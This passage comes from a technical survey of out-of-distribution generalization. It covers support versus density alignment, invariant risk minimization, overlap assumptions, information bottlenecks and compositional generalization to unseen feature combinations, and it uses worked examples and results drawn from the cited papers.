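Tong and colleagues tested the method on three tasks: from digits scanned by the postal service to MNIST digits, from computer-generated to real images (VisDA), and from one collection of photographs (STL) to another (CIFAR). The classes were equally common in the training data but increasingly unequal across the test distributions. With the strongest skew, the most common of the ten digits made up about 65% of the test distribution and the rarest about 0.6%. The table shows accuracy averaged over the classes for the first two tasks.

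| Method | Digits, equal classes | Digits, strongest skew | VisDA, equal classes | VisDA, strongest skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 71.9% | 71.3% | 49.5% | 45.3% |
| Densities aligned | 97.8% | 57.8% | 75.4% | 43.1% |
| Supports aligned | 94.1% | 90.4% | 64.8% | 52.5% |

When the classes stay equally common, aligning densities works better than aligning supports, by more than ten points on VisDA. When class frequencies are most skewed, aligning densities does worse than no alignment, while aligning supports still helps. The difference is even larger for the worst digit class, where accuracy was 0.9% with densities aligned and 68.4% with supports aligned. On the CIFAR photographs with the strongest skew, average accuracy was 63.3% with densities aligned, 65.8% without alignment and 67.8% with supports aligned.

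The relaxed alignment proposed in 2019 falls between distribution alignment and support alignment. It allows one density to exceed the other by up to a chosen factor, and Tong and colleagues show that it approaches support alignment as this factor grows. With a factor of five, it reached 81.5% accuracy on the digits task under the strongest skew.

Even if the overall supports match, test cows may have the same representations as training camels. In *CASUAL*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2023) therefore align supports separately for each class, using the network's own predictions because the test inputs have no labels. Their comparison skewed the classes in a different way. Under the strongest skew, aligning by class reached 88.3% accuracy on the digits and 63.2% on VisDA, compared with 84.7% and 60.1% for aligning overall supports. The relaxed method from 2019 was close behind on VisDA, at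 62.5%. Their bound also contains a joint error term like λ, which they assume to be small.

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.7 between a class-aware alignment loss and the gap between test and training error. Good alignment may therefore be a useful sign of a small gap on ordinary benchmarks, but it can't rule out the wrong representation. In the uncovered version, suppose the encoder keeps only the background and the classifier predicts "cow" for grass. The training and test representations then match perfectly in density and support, overall and within each predicted class, yet 90% of the test predictions are wrong.

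Alignment changes how a network represents the inputs it already has. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) contrasts it with diversification, which widens the training support by adding altered or synthetic images. In the uncovered version, diversification would add pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass.

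## Linear classifiers trained in several environments

Alignment methods need unlabelled test inputs, which a developer may not have. Labelled data from several training environments can also help identify the relevant features, because a spurious feature's relation to the label often changes between environments. Ahuja and colleagues worked out when such data are enough for linear classifiers. They state separate support overlap assumptions for the relevant features (called invariant features in this setting), the spurious features, and the two together.

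### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues, who devised the cow and camel thought experiment, also proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM). It splits a model into a representation and a predictor, and accepts a representation only if the same predictor has the lowest possible loss in every training environment. Among the accepted models, it chooses the one with the lowest average loss.

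A small regression example shows how this excludes a spurious feature. Suppose an outcome y equals its cause x₁ plus noise e₁, and an effect x₂ equals y plus noise e₂. The variance of e₂ is always 1, while x₁ and e₁ both have variance 1 in one environment and 2 in another. The best linear prediction of y depends on which features the model uses.

| Features used | First environment | Second environment |
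|---|---|---|
| Cause only | x₁ | x₁ |
| Effect only | 0.67x₂ | 0.80x₂ |
| Both | 0.50x₁ + 0.50x₂ | 0.33x₁ + 0.67x₂ |

IRM selects the model that uses only the cause, because no other model is the same in both environments. ERM on the pooled data would choose 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂, which has a lower training loss. But if a faulty instrument in a new environment reported every x₂ as 1,000, the ERM predictions would be wrong by about 600.

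An exact search for such representations is impractical, so most researchers use an approximation called IRMv1. It multiplies the model's output by a number w and measures how steeply each environment's loss changes at w = 1. It then adds the square of each slope to the training loss, which penalises the model if rescaling its output would lower the loss in any environment.

For linear regression with d features, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds the invariant predictor if there are more than 2d training environments that differ enough. With ten features, that means at least 21 environments. The theorem doesn't require support overlap, so the features can take entirely new values at test time.

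### Three kinds of overlap

Ahuja and colleagues asked whether classification works the same way. In their model, the label is 1 if a weighted sum of the invariant features is at least zero, and 0 otherwise. Noise then flips the label with a fixed probability q below one half. The learner sees only a linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features, but could recover both if it knew the mixing. Because of the mixing, a rule that depends on few of the original features may depend on all the observed ones, so preferring sparse rules doesn't solve the problem.

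The distribution of the features can differ between environments in any way, but the weights, the mixing and q stay fixed. No classifier can have an error rate below q in every environment, and the true rule has an error rate of exactly q in all of them. A learning method succeeds if its classifier also has an error rate of q in every environment, and fails otherwise.

The overlap assumptions compare a new environment with all the training environments pooled:

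- invariant overlap: every value of the invariant features in the new environment also occurred in training;
- spurious overlap: every value of the spurious features in the new environment also occurred in training;
- joint overlap: every combination of invariant and spurious values in the new environment also occurred in training.

All three are containment conditions. Joint overlap implies the other two, but they can both hold without it, as in the uncovered version of the cow and camel example.

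### A wedge of equally good boundaries

Without invariant overlap, many boundaries may fit the training data equally well. Suppose the invariant features are two measurements of an animal's shape, z₁ and z₂, and the animal is a cow if z₁ + z₂ is at least zero. In training, all cows lie in a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2), and all camels in a disc of radius 1 around (−2, −2). The true boundary, the line z₁ + z₂ = 0, runs between the discs.

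The gap between the discs lets us turn this line about the origin without touching either disc. For example, the line z₁ + 4z₂ = 0 also separates them. Turning the true boundary into this line sweeps out two opposite wedges, where the two rules disagree. The point (3, −1) lies in one of these wedges. The true rule gives 3 − 1 = 2, so the animal is a cow, while the other rule gives 3 − 4 = −1, so it is a camel. Suppose that in a new environment every animal is at (3, −1). Both rules fit the training data, so whichever answer a learner gives there, it misclassifies every animal under one of the rules. Additional training environments don't help if their animals also stay inside the two discs.

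Ahuja and colleagues prove that this happens under three conditions on the training data:

- the invariant features are bounded, so that no training point is further than some distance R from the origin;
- they are strictly separable, so that every training point is at least some distance c from the true boundary;
- there are at least two of them.

The boundary can then turn by any angle whose sine is less than c/R. If c is 1 and R is 5, it can turn about 11 degrees in each direction. Infinitely many rules therefore fit the training data, and no deterministic algorithm can succeed for more than one of them. Label noise doesn't change the argument. With only one invariant feature and a cut-off fixed at zero, the boundary can't move, but if the cut-off is unknown, it can lie anywhere in the gap between the classes.

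The result changes if the training data reach the boundary. Suppose cows and camels both come arbitrarily close to the same point on the line, other than the origin. Any line rotated about the origin would then mislabel some of them, so with enough data only the true line fits. The learned rule is then correct everywhere, including for test animals far outside the training support. Meeting only at the origin isn't enough, because if the two classes form opposite cones, the line can still rotate between them without mislabeling any animals. With more than two invariant features, the classes must meet at enough points to fix the whole boundary.

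*Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) points out that overlap can be unnecessary even when there is a gap. It replaces invariant overlap with the weaker condition that every linear classifier that is optimal on the invariant features in training must also be optimal on them in the new environment. An animal at (10, 10) is far outside the training support, but every line through the origin that separates the discs puts it on the cows' side. The condition therefore only requires test inputs to lie outside the wedges.

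### Why regression is different

In regression, the training outcomes are numbers instead of classes. Suppose the outcome is az₁ + bz₂ without noise, and the training data include outcomes of 4 at (2, 2) and 3 at (2, 1). Then 2a + 2b = 4 and 2a + b = 3, so a and b are both 1, and the outcome at (3, −1) must be 2. A class label at (2, 2) would show only that 2a + 2b is at least zero, which many pairs of coefficients satisfy.

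When outcomes are noisy, the learner needs more data to estimate the coefficients but still doesn't need overlap. If a spurious feature is correlated with the noise, ERM gives it some weight, which IRM can avoid when there are enough environments. Ahuja and colleagues also checked that the condition on how the environments differ doesn't implicitly require overlap. It restricts only averages of products of variables, and training data from a bounded region can satisfy it. However, the guarantee depends on the relation also being linear at the new points, which the learner can't confirm from the training data.

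### When a classifier can safely use the background

Suppose that invariant overlap holds, the classes are strictly separable, and all training features are bounded. If joint overlap also holds, ERM and IRM both succeed, because a classifier that is correct on the training support is also correct on any test support contained in it.

A successful classifier can use spurious features. With shape and background again coded as +1 or −1, a classifier with a shape weight of 1 and a background weight of 0.1 classifies all four kinds of picture correctly, because the background cannot outweigh the shape.

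That changes if the background can take new values. Suppose the background feature measures how much grass or sand a picture shows, and a new environment contains a cow with a background value of −20. Its score is 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier labels it a camel. A large enough background value can reverse the answer however small the background weight is. ERM can't exclude such classifiers because they make no training errors. IRM can't exclude them either, because a classifier with no errors in any training environment is the best possible in all of them.

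When Ahuja and colleagues write that ERM and IRM fail here, they mean that some solutions to each fail. A particular training algorithm may still find a good one. In this example, the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight, but they note that this isn't guaranteed when the labels are noisy and the features are mixed.

The uncovered version falls between these two results because only joint overlap fails. A classifier labels every training picture correctly as long as its two weights have a positive sum. The background rule, with weights of 0 and 1, therefore satisfies both ERM and IRM, even though its test error is 90%.

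### Adding an information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is the principle that a representation should keep the information needed to predict the label and as little else as possible. Ahuja and colleagues measure how much information a representation keeps by its entropy, which is higher when a variable takes many different values with similar probabilities. In the covered version, shape and background each have an entropy of 1 bit, and together they have about 1.47 bits. Background alone leaves a 10% training error, so shape alone is the lowest-entropy representation with no training errors.

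Bottleneck ERM chooses the model with the lowest entropy among those with the lowest training error. Bottleneck IRM does the same among models that also satisfy IRM's condition. Ahuja and colleagues prove that both succeed with invariant overlap alone if, in training, each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant features plus independent, bounded, zero-mean noise.

Under that assumption, any score that uses spurious features equals a score based on the invariant features plus independent noise. Removing the noise doesn't create any training errors. A cow's score is at least zero for every value of the noise, including those that lower the score, so it is also at least zero without the noise. Removing the noise also reduces the entropy, because adding independent noise always increases it. The solution with the lowest entropy therefore uses no spurious features, so their values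 at test time don't affect its predictions.

The proof does not work without the noise. In the uncovered version, the background matches the shape in every training picture, so shape alone, background alone and the two together all have an entropy of 1 bit. The bottleneck therefore does not favor shape.

The bottleneck can also favour the wrong feature. In one example from Deng and Jia, the invariant feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature is 1 or −1 in one training environment and 0.5 or −0.5 in another, and its sign always matches the label. Both features predict perfectly, but the invariant one has an entropy of about 2.58 bits and the spurious one only 1 bit. The bottleneck therefore selects the spurious feature, and when its sign reverses at test time, the error rate is 100%. In their other example, the spurious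 feature is constant within each training environment, so its entropy there is zero, and the test error is 50%. Invariant overlap holds in both examples. The same problem could arise in photographs, where an animal's outline changes with its pose while the colour of the ground may vary little.

The bottleneck is also insufficient without IRM when a spurious feature contains information about the label that the invariant features lack. Suppose a digit predicts a noisy label correctly 75% of the time, while its colour matches that label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in another. Colour is the better predictor in training, so bottleneck ERM provides no basis for rejecting it, but IRM can reject it because the colour's reliability varies between environments. Ahuja and colleagues recommend combining the two methods when developers don't know which situation they face.

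In practice, they penalise the variance of the model's output, because entropy is hard to minimise directly and a low variance limits it. For the two-feature example with 90% matched pictures, they show that the penalty also speeds up the slow decline of the background weight. When training with the penalty has reduced that weight to 0.1% of the shape weight, training for the same time without it leaves the background weight at 9% or more.

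### Results on the linear unit tests

The linear unit tests are small problems that Aubin and colleagues designed for such methods. Example 2 is the earlier version of the cow and camel problem, with five shape features, five background features and 10,000 examples in each training environment. In Example 3, the direction of the spurious features changes with each environment, and the invariant features separate the classes by only a small margin. "Scrambled" versions mix all the features. The table gives the test error rates that Ahuja and colleagues report.

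| Problem | Environments | ERM | IRM | Bottleneck ERM | Bottleneck IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, scrambled | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Example 2, scrambled | 6 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

IRM's error of 0.45 on Example 2 matches that of a classifier that uses only the background. Cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the three environments, so when the backgrounds are shuffled at test time, such a classifier is wrong 43%, 50% and 42% of the time, or 45% on average.

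These failures come from the difference in feature scale, not from missing support. The three environments contain about 900 mismatched examples in total, and shuffling creates no new background values, so in principle ERM has enough information to reject the background. But the shape values are about a hundred times smaller than the background values. As Aubin and colleagues note, using shape alone requires large weights, which gradient descent is slow to reach. Example 2 therefore shows that the bottleneck helps with training, but it doesn't test what happens when spurious features take new values.

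With six environments, bottleneck ERM still works on Example 2, but the combined method fails, with an error of 0.43. This may be because it has two penalties to tune in the same 20 random trials, and because the validation data come from the training environments, where the background rule is wrong only a few percent of the time.

Extra environments help IRM on Example 3. With five spurious features, no boundary based on those features alone can work equally well in all six environments. On Example 1, a regression problem, IRM does best with three environments, as the theory predicts. Its mean squared error is 11.2, compared with 13.4 for ERM and 10.4 for a model trained on data with shuffled spurious features.

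### Images and nonlinear models

Ahuja and colleagues also tested neural networks on images. In one set of coloured digits, the colour depends on the digit in training and is random at test time. In another, the colour depends on a noisy label, as described above, and usually contradicts it at test time. The other tests used camera-trap photographs from a new location, and objects from the COCO image collection on backgrounds of new colours.

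| Test accuracy | ERM | IRM | Bottleneck ERM | Bottleneck IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour follows digit | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Digits, colour follows noisy label | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Camera traps | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| COCO objects | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

The bottleneck improves on ERM in every row, but it can still fall far short of a network trained with random colours, which reached 99.0% on the first set of digits. The camera-trap figures come from three runs at one test location, and ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The good results on the digits with noisy labels depended on using test-environment data to set the penalties. When Ahuja and colleagues tuned on training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%.

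Xiao and Madhyastha (2021), in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation*, showed that IRMv1 can be unstable under small changes and can generalise worse than ERM. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, explain why the IRMv1 penalty often gives little protection in large networks. The penalty is the squared slope of the loss, which can't exceed 2L times the loss if the loss is never negative and its slope changes at a rate of at most L. A network that brings its training loss close to zero therefore usually has a penalty close to zero, whichever features it uses.

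They propose to exaggerate the differences between environments by giving some of them negative weight in the penalty, and report better accuracy than existing IRM variants on four image datasets. But this penalty also approaches zero when the loss on every training example does, so a network that uses backgrounds to fit the uncovered pictures perfectly would still incur almost no penalty.

Methods with proofs also have limits. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) uses the linear unit tests to evaluate a method that estimates the invariant features directly, but it modifies Example 3 because the original violates one of the method's assumptions. The theorems of Ahuja and colleagues assume that the observed inputs are a linear mixture of the underlying features. If the mixture is nonlinear, as with the pixels of a photograph, a learner would first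 have to recover those features. Ahuja and colleagues note that existing ways of doing this need strong assumptions about how the features depend on each other.

The bottleneck is also harder to apply to complex inputs. According to *Refining the Information Bottleneck via Adversarial Information Separation* (2026), a tight bottleneck discards subtle but useful features, while a loose one lets noise through. It cites Xie and Li's argument that a feature can seem redundant in training but be crucial in a new environment. The invariant feature in Deng and Jia's six-value example is one such feature, because the spurious feature makes it redundant until the environment changes.

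## When unseen combinations can be inferred from seen ones

In the uncovered version of the cow and camel example, training includes both shapes and both backgrounds but only two of their four combinations. In *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023) use the term combinatorial distribution shift for cases like this, where training covers the values of each feature separately but the test distribution contains pairs of values missing from training. To label those pairs, a learner has to assume something about how the features combine, and two assumptions can fit the training data equally well but give those pairs opposite labels.

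### A table with one missing cell

Suppose a clinic labels patients "high risk" if their chance of a stroke in the next ten years is above 5.5%. That chance depends on age and blood pressure, and past records show this risk for three kinds of patient.

| | Normal blood pressure | High blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 2% | 4% |
| Older | 3% | unknown |

If the effects add, high blood pressure raises the risk by two points at any age, so the missing risk is 3 + 2 = 5% and the patient is not high risk. If the effects multiply, high blood pressure doubles the risk at any age, so the missing risk is 3 × 2 = 6% and the patient is high risk. Both rules fit the three known cells exactly. More records from these three groups would make the known risks more precise but would not help to choose between the rules.

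A multiplicative rule, which gives each row and each column a number and multiplies them, can also leave the missing cell completely undetermined. If the top-left cell is 0, the number for its row or its column must be 0. Suppose the row's number is 0, so that younger patients have no risk at either blood pressure. The number for high blood pressure could then be anything, because multiplying it by 0 always gives 0. The risk for older patients with high blood pressure could therefore be anything too.

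The clinic can estimate the risks themselves from how many patients had strokes. If it knew only that all three known kinds of patient were below the threshold, the additive rule would not determine the fourth label. Risks of 2%, 4% and 3% imply a fourth risk of 5%, but risks of 2%, 5% and 5% imply 8%.

### Additive scores

Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, studied sums of terms in which each term can be any function of one feature or a small group of features. They proved that such models can extrapolate to new combinations under two conditions. The distribution of each feature (or group) must not change much between training and test, although the joint distribution may change a great deal. The covariance matrix of the features must also be well-conditioned, which rules out features that are almost linearly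 dependent in training.

The stroke table shows why correlation between features matters. If the true rule and the learned rule are both additive, so is the difference between them, and the error in the missing cell is the sum of the errors in the two cells next to it, minus the error in the top-left cell. When the three known groups are equally large, the squared error in the missing cell is at most 9 times the average squared error in training. If younger patients with normal blood pressure make up only 5% of the training data and the other two groups 47.5% each, the correlation between age and blood pressure strengthens from −0.5 to about −0.9, and the factor of 9 rises to about 24. If the small group is missing from the training data, the features are perfectly correlated and the error in the missing cell has no upper limit.

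For larger tables, we can draw a point for every row and every column, and join a row to a column whenever training includes their cell. If the lines link all the points into a single connected network, the seen cells determine the whole table under an additive rule. If two additive rules agree on every seen cell, their difference is a row number plus a column number, and it is zero wherever a line joins the two. Because the network is connected, every row must have the same number and every column its negative, so the two rules agree on every cell.

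If the points fall into two unconnected parts, the seen cells don't determine all the unseen ones. Adding 1 to the value of every row in one part and subtracting 1 from the value of every column in that part leaves every seen cell unchanged, but changes the cells that pair a row from one part with a column from the other. Connecting n rows and n columns takes at least 2n − 1 seen cells, or 19 of the 100 cells in a ten-by-ten table.

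Any seen cells beyond that minimum provide a check on additivity. If training includes all four corners of a rectangle in the table, additivity requires the two sums of opposite corners to be equal. A failed check refutes additivity, but passing every check doesn't confirm it for the unseen cells, because a rule that departs from additivity only in an unseen cell fits the training data just as well. Cells can also be missing for a reason that makes additivity fail there. If doctors never prescribe two drugs together because the drugs interact, an additive rule may pass every check on the pairs they do prescribe and still be badly wrong about that pair.

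Putting interacting features into one group allows for some interactions, but training must then include that group's combinations. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024) describes tasks where a cue determines which of two other features the learner should respond to. It shows that the correct response is then a sum of two terms, one for the cue and the first feature and one for the cue and the second. A learner that has seen each feature value with each cue can therefore handle new pairings of the two features. If two cues have the same meaning but some feature values have appeared with only one of them, the additive form doesn't extend to those values with the other cue, although a learner that knew the cues were interchangeable could work out the answer.

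*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) allows interactions by passing a sum of feature effects through a nonlinear function. Its model adds random noise before applying the function. This can help to choose between the additive and multiplicative rules for a table with known values of 2, 4 and 3, if the values are, for example, average blood measurements rather than risks. The additive rule leaves the sum unchanged, while the multiplicative rule takes its exponential. If the noise enters before this step, the additive rule predicts the same spread of measurements in every cell, and the multiplicative rule predicts twice as much spread around 4 as around 2. The data can then favour one rule, but only under an assumption about where the noise enters. The method also assumes that the interaction part is monotonic.

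### Bilinear scores and matrix completion

Simchowitz and colleagues make a broader assumption. They describe each value of either feature by a list of numbers, with all lists the same length. The expected outcome for a pair is the inner product of its two lists, which is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions. With one number per list, this is the multiplicative rule. Two numbers per list are enough to include every additive rule as well, since a + b = a × 1 + 1 × b. Filling in a table under this assumption is called matrix completion, and the shortest list length that can reproduce the full table is the table's rank.

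A broader assumption requires more coverage. Lists of two numbers can produce any two-by-two table, so three known cells reveal nothing about the fourth. A three-by-three table with one gap does contain enough information:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Row 3 | 5 | 7 | unknown |

If the rank is two, row 3 must be a weighted sum of the other rows. The only weights that give 5 and 7 are −2 for row 1 and 3 for row 2, so the missing value is −2 × 5 + 3 × 6 = 8. The additive rule also gives 8, but this calculation doesn't depend on additivity. If the rank were three, the missing value could be anything.

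The theorem requires that the values of each feature can be split into two groups, dividing the table into four blocks, so that training covers every block except the one that combines the two second groups. In the three-by-three table, rows 1 and 2 form the first group and row 3 the second, and the columns are split the same way. Training covers a block if the density ratio between the block and the training distribution is bounded. The four blocks together must cover the test distribution in the same sense.

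Simchowitz and colleagues add a change-of-covariance condition to handle the zero cell. For both features, the average square of the lists in the second group must be at most a fixed multiple κ of that in the first group, in every direction. In the stroke table, the multiplicative rule gives older patients a number 1.5 times that of younger patients, and high blood pressure a number twice that of normal blood pressure. The squares of these ratios are 2.25 and 4, so κ is 4. If the number for younger patients were 0, no κ would be large enough.

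A small value in the top-left cell makes κ large and the inferred value unstable. The inferred value is 4 × 3 / 0.1 = 120 if that cell is 0.1, but 60 if it is 0.2. Even in the original table, measuring 2.2% instead of 2% lowers the inferred risk from 6% to 5.45% and changes the label.

Previous guarantees for tables with systematic gaps required an exact low rank or a sharp drop in importance from one direction to the next. Simchowitz and colleagues allow lists of unlimited length if the importance of the i-th direction falls at least as fast as i^−(1+γ) for some γ > 0. They prove that the excess risk of a two-stage training method then approaches zero as the data grow. For ordinary single-stage ERM, their guarantee requires γ > 3 and also requires the learned lists to be well-conditioned, which training doesn't ensure.

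The training data can't confirm the change-of-covariance condition, because a direction with zero weight in both first groups but not in the second groups would contribute only to the missing block.

### Additive energies

A photograph doesn't come with its shape and background listed as features. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, therefore make an assumption about how pictures depend on their attributes, such as the kind of animal and the kind of background. For each value of each attribute, an energy function measures how badly a picture fits that value. The probability density of a picture x, given its animal and background, is proportional to

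exp(−E₁(x, animal) − E₂(x, background)).

A picture is therefore likely only if it fits both descriptions. The energy functions can take almost any form, including neural networks. This assumption is less restrictive than the one in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), which treats the picture itself as a sum of one image per object. Mahajan and colleagues point out that additive decoders allow only one picture for each combination of attributes.

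Taking logarithms turns the density into a sum, so the additive rule for the stroke table now applies to each picture:

log p(x | cow, sand) = log p(x | cow, grass) + log p(x | camel, sand) − log p(x | camel, grass) + constant.

The constant is the same for every picture and makes the total probability equal 1. If a learned model also has the additive form and matches the true densities for the three combinations on the right, it must match the density for cows on sand.

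Mahajan and colleagues write each combination as a string of zeros and ones to describe which combinations this argument covers. With cow as 10, camel as 01, grass as 10 and sand as 01, the cow on sand is 1001, which equals 1010 + 0101 − 0110. The discrete affine hull of the training combinations contains every combination whose string is a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that may be negative but must add up to 1. For two attributes, these are the cells whose row and column are connected by the lines described earlier. The density of every combination in the hull can be inferred from the training densities, and Mahajan and colleagues prove that no such guarantee is possible outside it.

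The hull can come to include every combination after relatively few have been seen. With m attributes of d values each, 2c(md + d log d) randomly drawn combinations are enough for the hull to include all d^m with a probability above 1 − 1/c, if d is large enough. For five attributes with ten values each, there are 100,000 possible combinations, and the formula gives about 1,460 draws for a probability above 90%. A well-chosen set needs only 1 + m(d − 1) combinations, or 46 in this example.

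Modelling the density of whole photographs is difficult, so compositional risk minimization (CRM) trains a classifier instead. The classifier predicts the full combination of attributes from the sum of the learned energies, the frequency of each combination in training and a learned offset for each one. CRM then replaces the training frequencies with those expected at test time, or with equal frequencies if the test frequencies are unknown. It calculates an offset for every unseen combination by averaging over the training photographs, which is a form of importance weighting. The probability of each animal is the sum of its probabilities across all backgrounds.

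Mahajan and colleagues show why the adjustment matters with an example of four overlapping clouds of points. In a version with cows and camels, each picture gives noisy measurements of shape and background. Shape averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, background averages 1 for grass and −1 for sand, and both measurements have a standard deviation of 1. The training data contains every combination except cows on sand, in equal numbers. A typical cow on sand measures 1 for shape and −1 for background. In training, only 47% of pictures with these measurements show a cow, so the best classifier for the training distribution predicts "camel". When all four combinations are equally common, the probability of a cow is 88%, and CRM can calculate this from the training data.

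In this example, the training support contains the test support because noise can produce any pair of measurements from any combination of attributes. Mahajan and colleagues assume this containment in general, so the training distribution covers every picture that can appear at test, even though it lacks some combinations of attributes. The relation between picture and label therefore changes between training and test, as in concept shift.

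This assumption is also a weakness in practice, because the guarantee requires exact training probabilities for every possible picture, including those that resemble the unseen combination. In the example, about 10% of training pictures have a positive shape measurement and a negative background measurement. If the averages were 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, that share would be about 0.09%. When the combinations differ more clearly, there are fewer examples for learning those probabilities, and the answer depends more on the assumed form.

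Mahajan and colleagues tested CRM by removing one group at a time from the training and validation data of standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, average worst-group accuracy was 43.0% for ERM and 78.7% for CRM, but only 55.7% for CRM without the calculated offsets. Logit correction, an existing method that doesn't rely on this theory, reached 75.5%, so most of the improvement over ERM on Waterbirds didn't require additive energies. The difference between logit correction and CRM was larger on CelebA, where they reached 57.4% and 81.8%. In all these tests, CRM required labels for the spurious attribute as well as for the class.

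### Representations that add up

The same additive structure can occur inside a network. A representation is linearly factored if the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector for each of its feature values, such as a cow vector plus a sand vector. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) proved in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that if a representation is linearly factored and has two features with n values each, two combinations per value are enough to learn a linear classifier that is right on all the others. With ten shapes and ten backgrounds, the learner can infer 80 combinations from the other 20.

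In the proof, shape 1 appears with backgrounds 1 and 2, shape 2 with backgrounds 2 and 3, and so on up to shape n, which appears with backgrounds n and 1. Each of these 2n combinations has the same number of pictures, and together they form a single closed loop. Without such a connection, two combinations per value are not always enough. Suppose there are four shapes and four backgrounds, and training pairs shapes 1 and 2 with backgrounds 1 and 2, and shapes 3 and 4 with backgrounds 3 and 4. Each value again appears in two combinations. But we can add any vector to the vectors for shapes 1 and 2 and subtract it from those for backgrounds 1 and 2 without changing the vector for any combination seen in training. The vector for shape 1 on background 3 does change, so the training data don't determine it.

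The 2n combinations give only 2n − 1 independent equations, not 2n as the published proof states. The combinations with matching numbers include every shape and every background once, and so do the remaining combinations, so both sets have the same total. The conclusion still holds because the proof centres the vectors for each feature so that they sum to zero, which supplies the missing equation. The extra combination is still useful because comparing the two totals tests whether the representation is factored.

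Uselis and colleagues also assume that the vectors for both features together span 2n − 1 dimensions. Their proof uses the further condition that differences between shapes can't be built from differences between backgrounds. Without that condition, two different combinations could have the same representation, and no classifier could then tell them apart.

The theorem assumes a factored representation. In the paper's training experiments, networks developed a strongly factored representation only when trained on more than about three quarters of all combinations, far more than the theorem requires.

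A later paper, *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), gives a reason to expect this structure in any network that handles new combinations well. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh consider features with two values each and linear classifiers trained on a fixed representation. They require every classifier trained on an acceptable set of combinations to be right on all combinations, and to give the same probabilities whichever acceptable set it was trained on. They prove that the representation must then be linearly factored, with the differences for one feature at right angles to those for another. They call the strict requirement of identical probabilities an idealization. On widely used image networks, a sum of one vector per value explained 40% to 60% of the variation in the relevant part of the representation,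 compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline. Networks where the sum explained more of the variation also did better on unseen combinations.

### Connecting shape and background

In the uncovered version of the cow and camel example, one line joins cow to grass and another joins camel to sand, but no line connects the two pairs. The affine hull contains only the two combinations seen in training, and the block condition fails because it requires three of the four cells. A factored representation doesn't help either, because the two seen combinations differ by the cow-camel difference plus the grass-sand difference, and the training data can't separate these two differences.

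Additivity still excludes two of the four classifiers that fit the training pictures if the scores must equal the labels, coded as 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The two missing scores must then sum to zero, as the two known scores do, so one missing picture is a cow and the other a camel. This leaves only the shape rule and the background rule, as the preference for few features did. If the additive score only needs to have the correct sign, all four classifiers remain possible.

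Under the same assumption about scores, a label for one of the two unseen combinations is enough to infer the other. If a cow on sand is labelled "cow", a camel on grass must be a camel. The multiplicative rule gives the same answer with this coding, but not if a camel is coded as 0. A camel on grass labelled 0 would then make the camel's number zero, and the score of a cow on sand could be anything. With CRM or a factored representation, the learner needs more than one picture of the extra combination, because it has to estimate a density or an average vector for it.

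Labelling the backgrounds separately adds no information if only the existing training pictures are labelled, because every picture labelled "cow" would also be labelled "grass" and every picture labelled "camel" would also be labelled "sand".

Labelled pictures of empty landscapes would help. They add a third row to the table, "no animal", with both its grass and sand cells filled. Lines now connect cow to camel through grass, "no animal" and sand. A cow on sand equals a cow on grass, minus empty grass, plus empty sand, so it lies in the affine hull. A factored representation allows the same calculation. The learner still has to assume that changing grass to sand has the same effect on the energies or vectors whether or not an animal is present.

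Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, use a different kind of assumption, intended mainly for backgrounds that never occurred in training. They assume that the label depends only on hidden factors that stay within their training range. If the other factors affect few enough pixels, the learner can identify the factors that determine the label, however much the others change, so it can recognize a cow even on the moon. If the other factors can affect every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the change must be moderate and the classes clearly distinct.

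For pictures the training data doesn't cover, the assumption that only a few pixels change favours whichever part of the picture is larger. A cow on sand shares more pixels with a cow on grass if the animal fills most of the frame, so the learner correctly labels it "cow". If the animal is small, the picture shares more pixels with a camel on sand, and the learner wrongly labels it "camel".

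## Experiments on unseen combinations

Ordinary training doesn't force a network to treat shape and background as separate contributions that add up, so experiments are needed to find out whether networks still classify unseen combinations correctly. Researchers withhold some combinations from training, make sure that each individual value, such as a particular shape or background, still appears in the training data, and then test on the withheld combinations.

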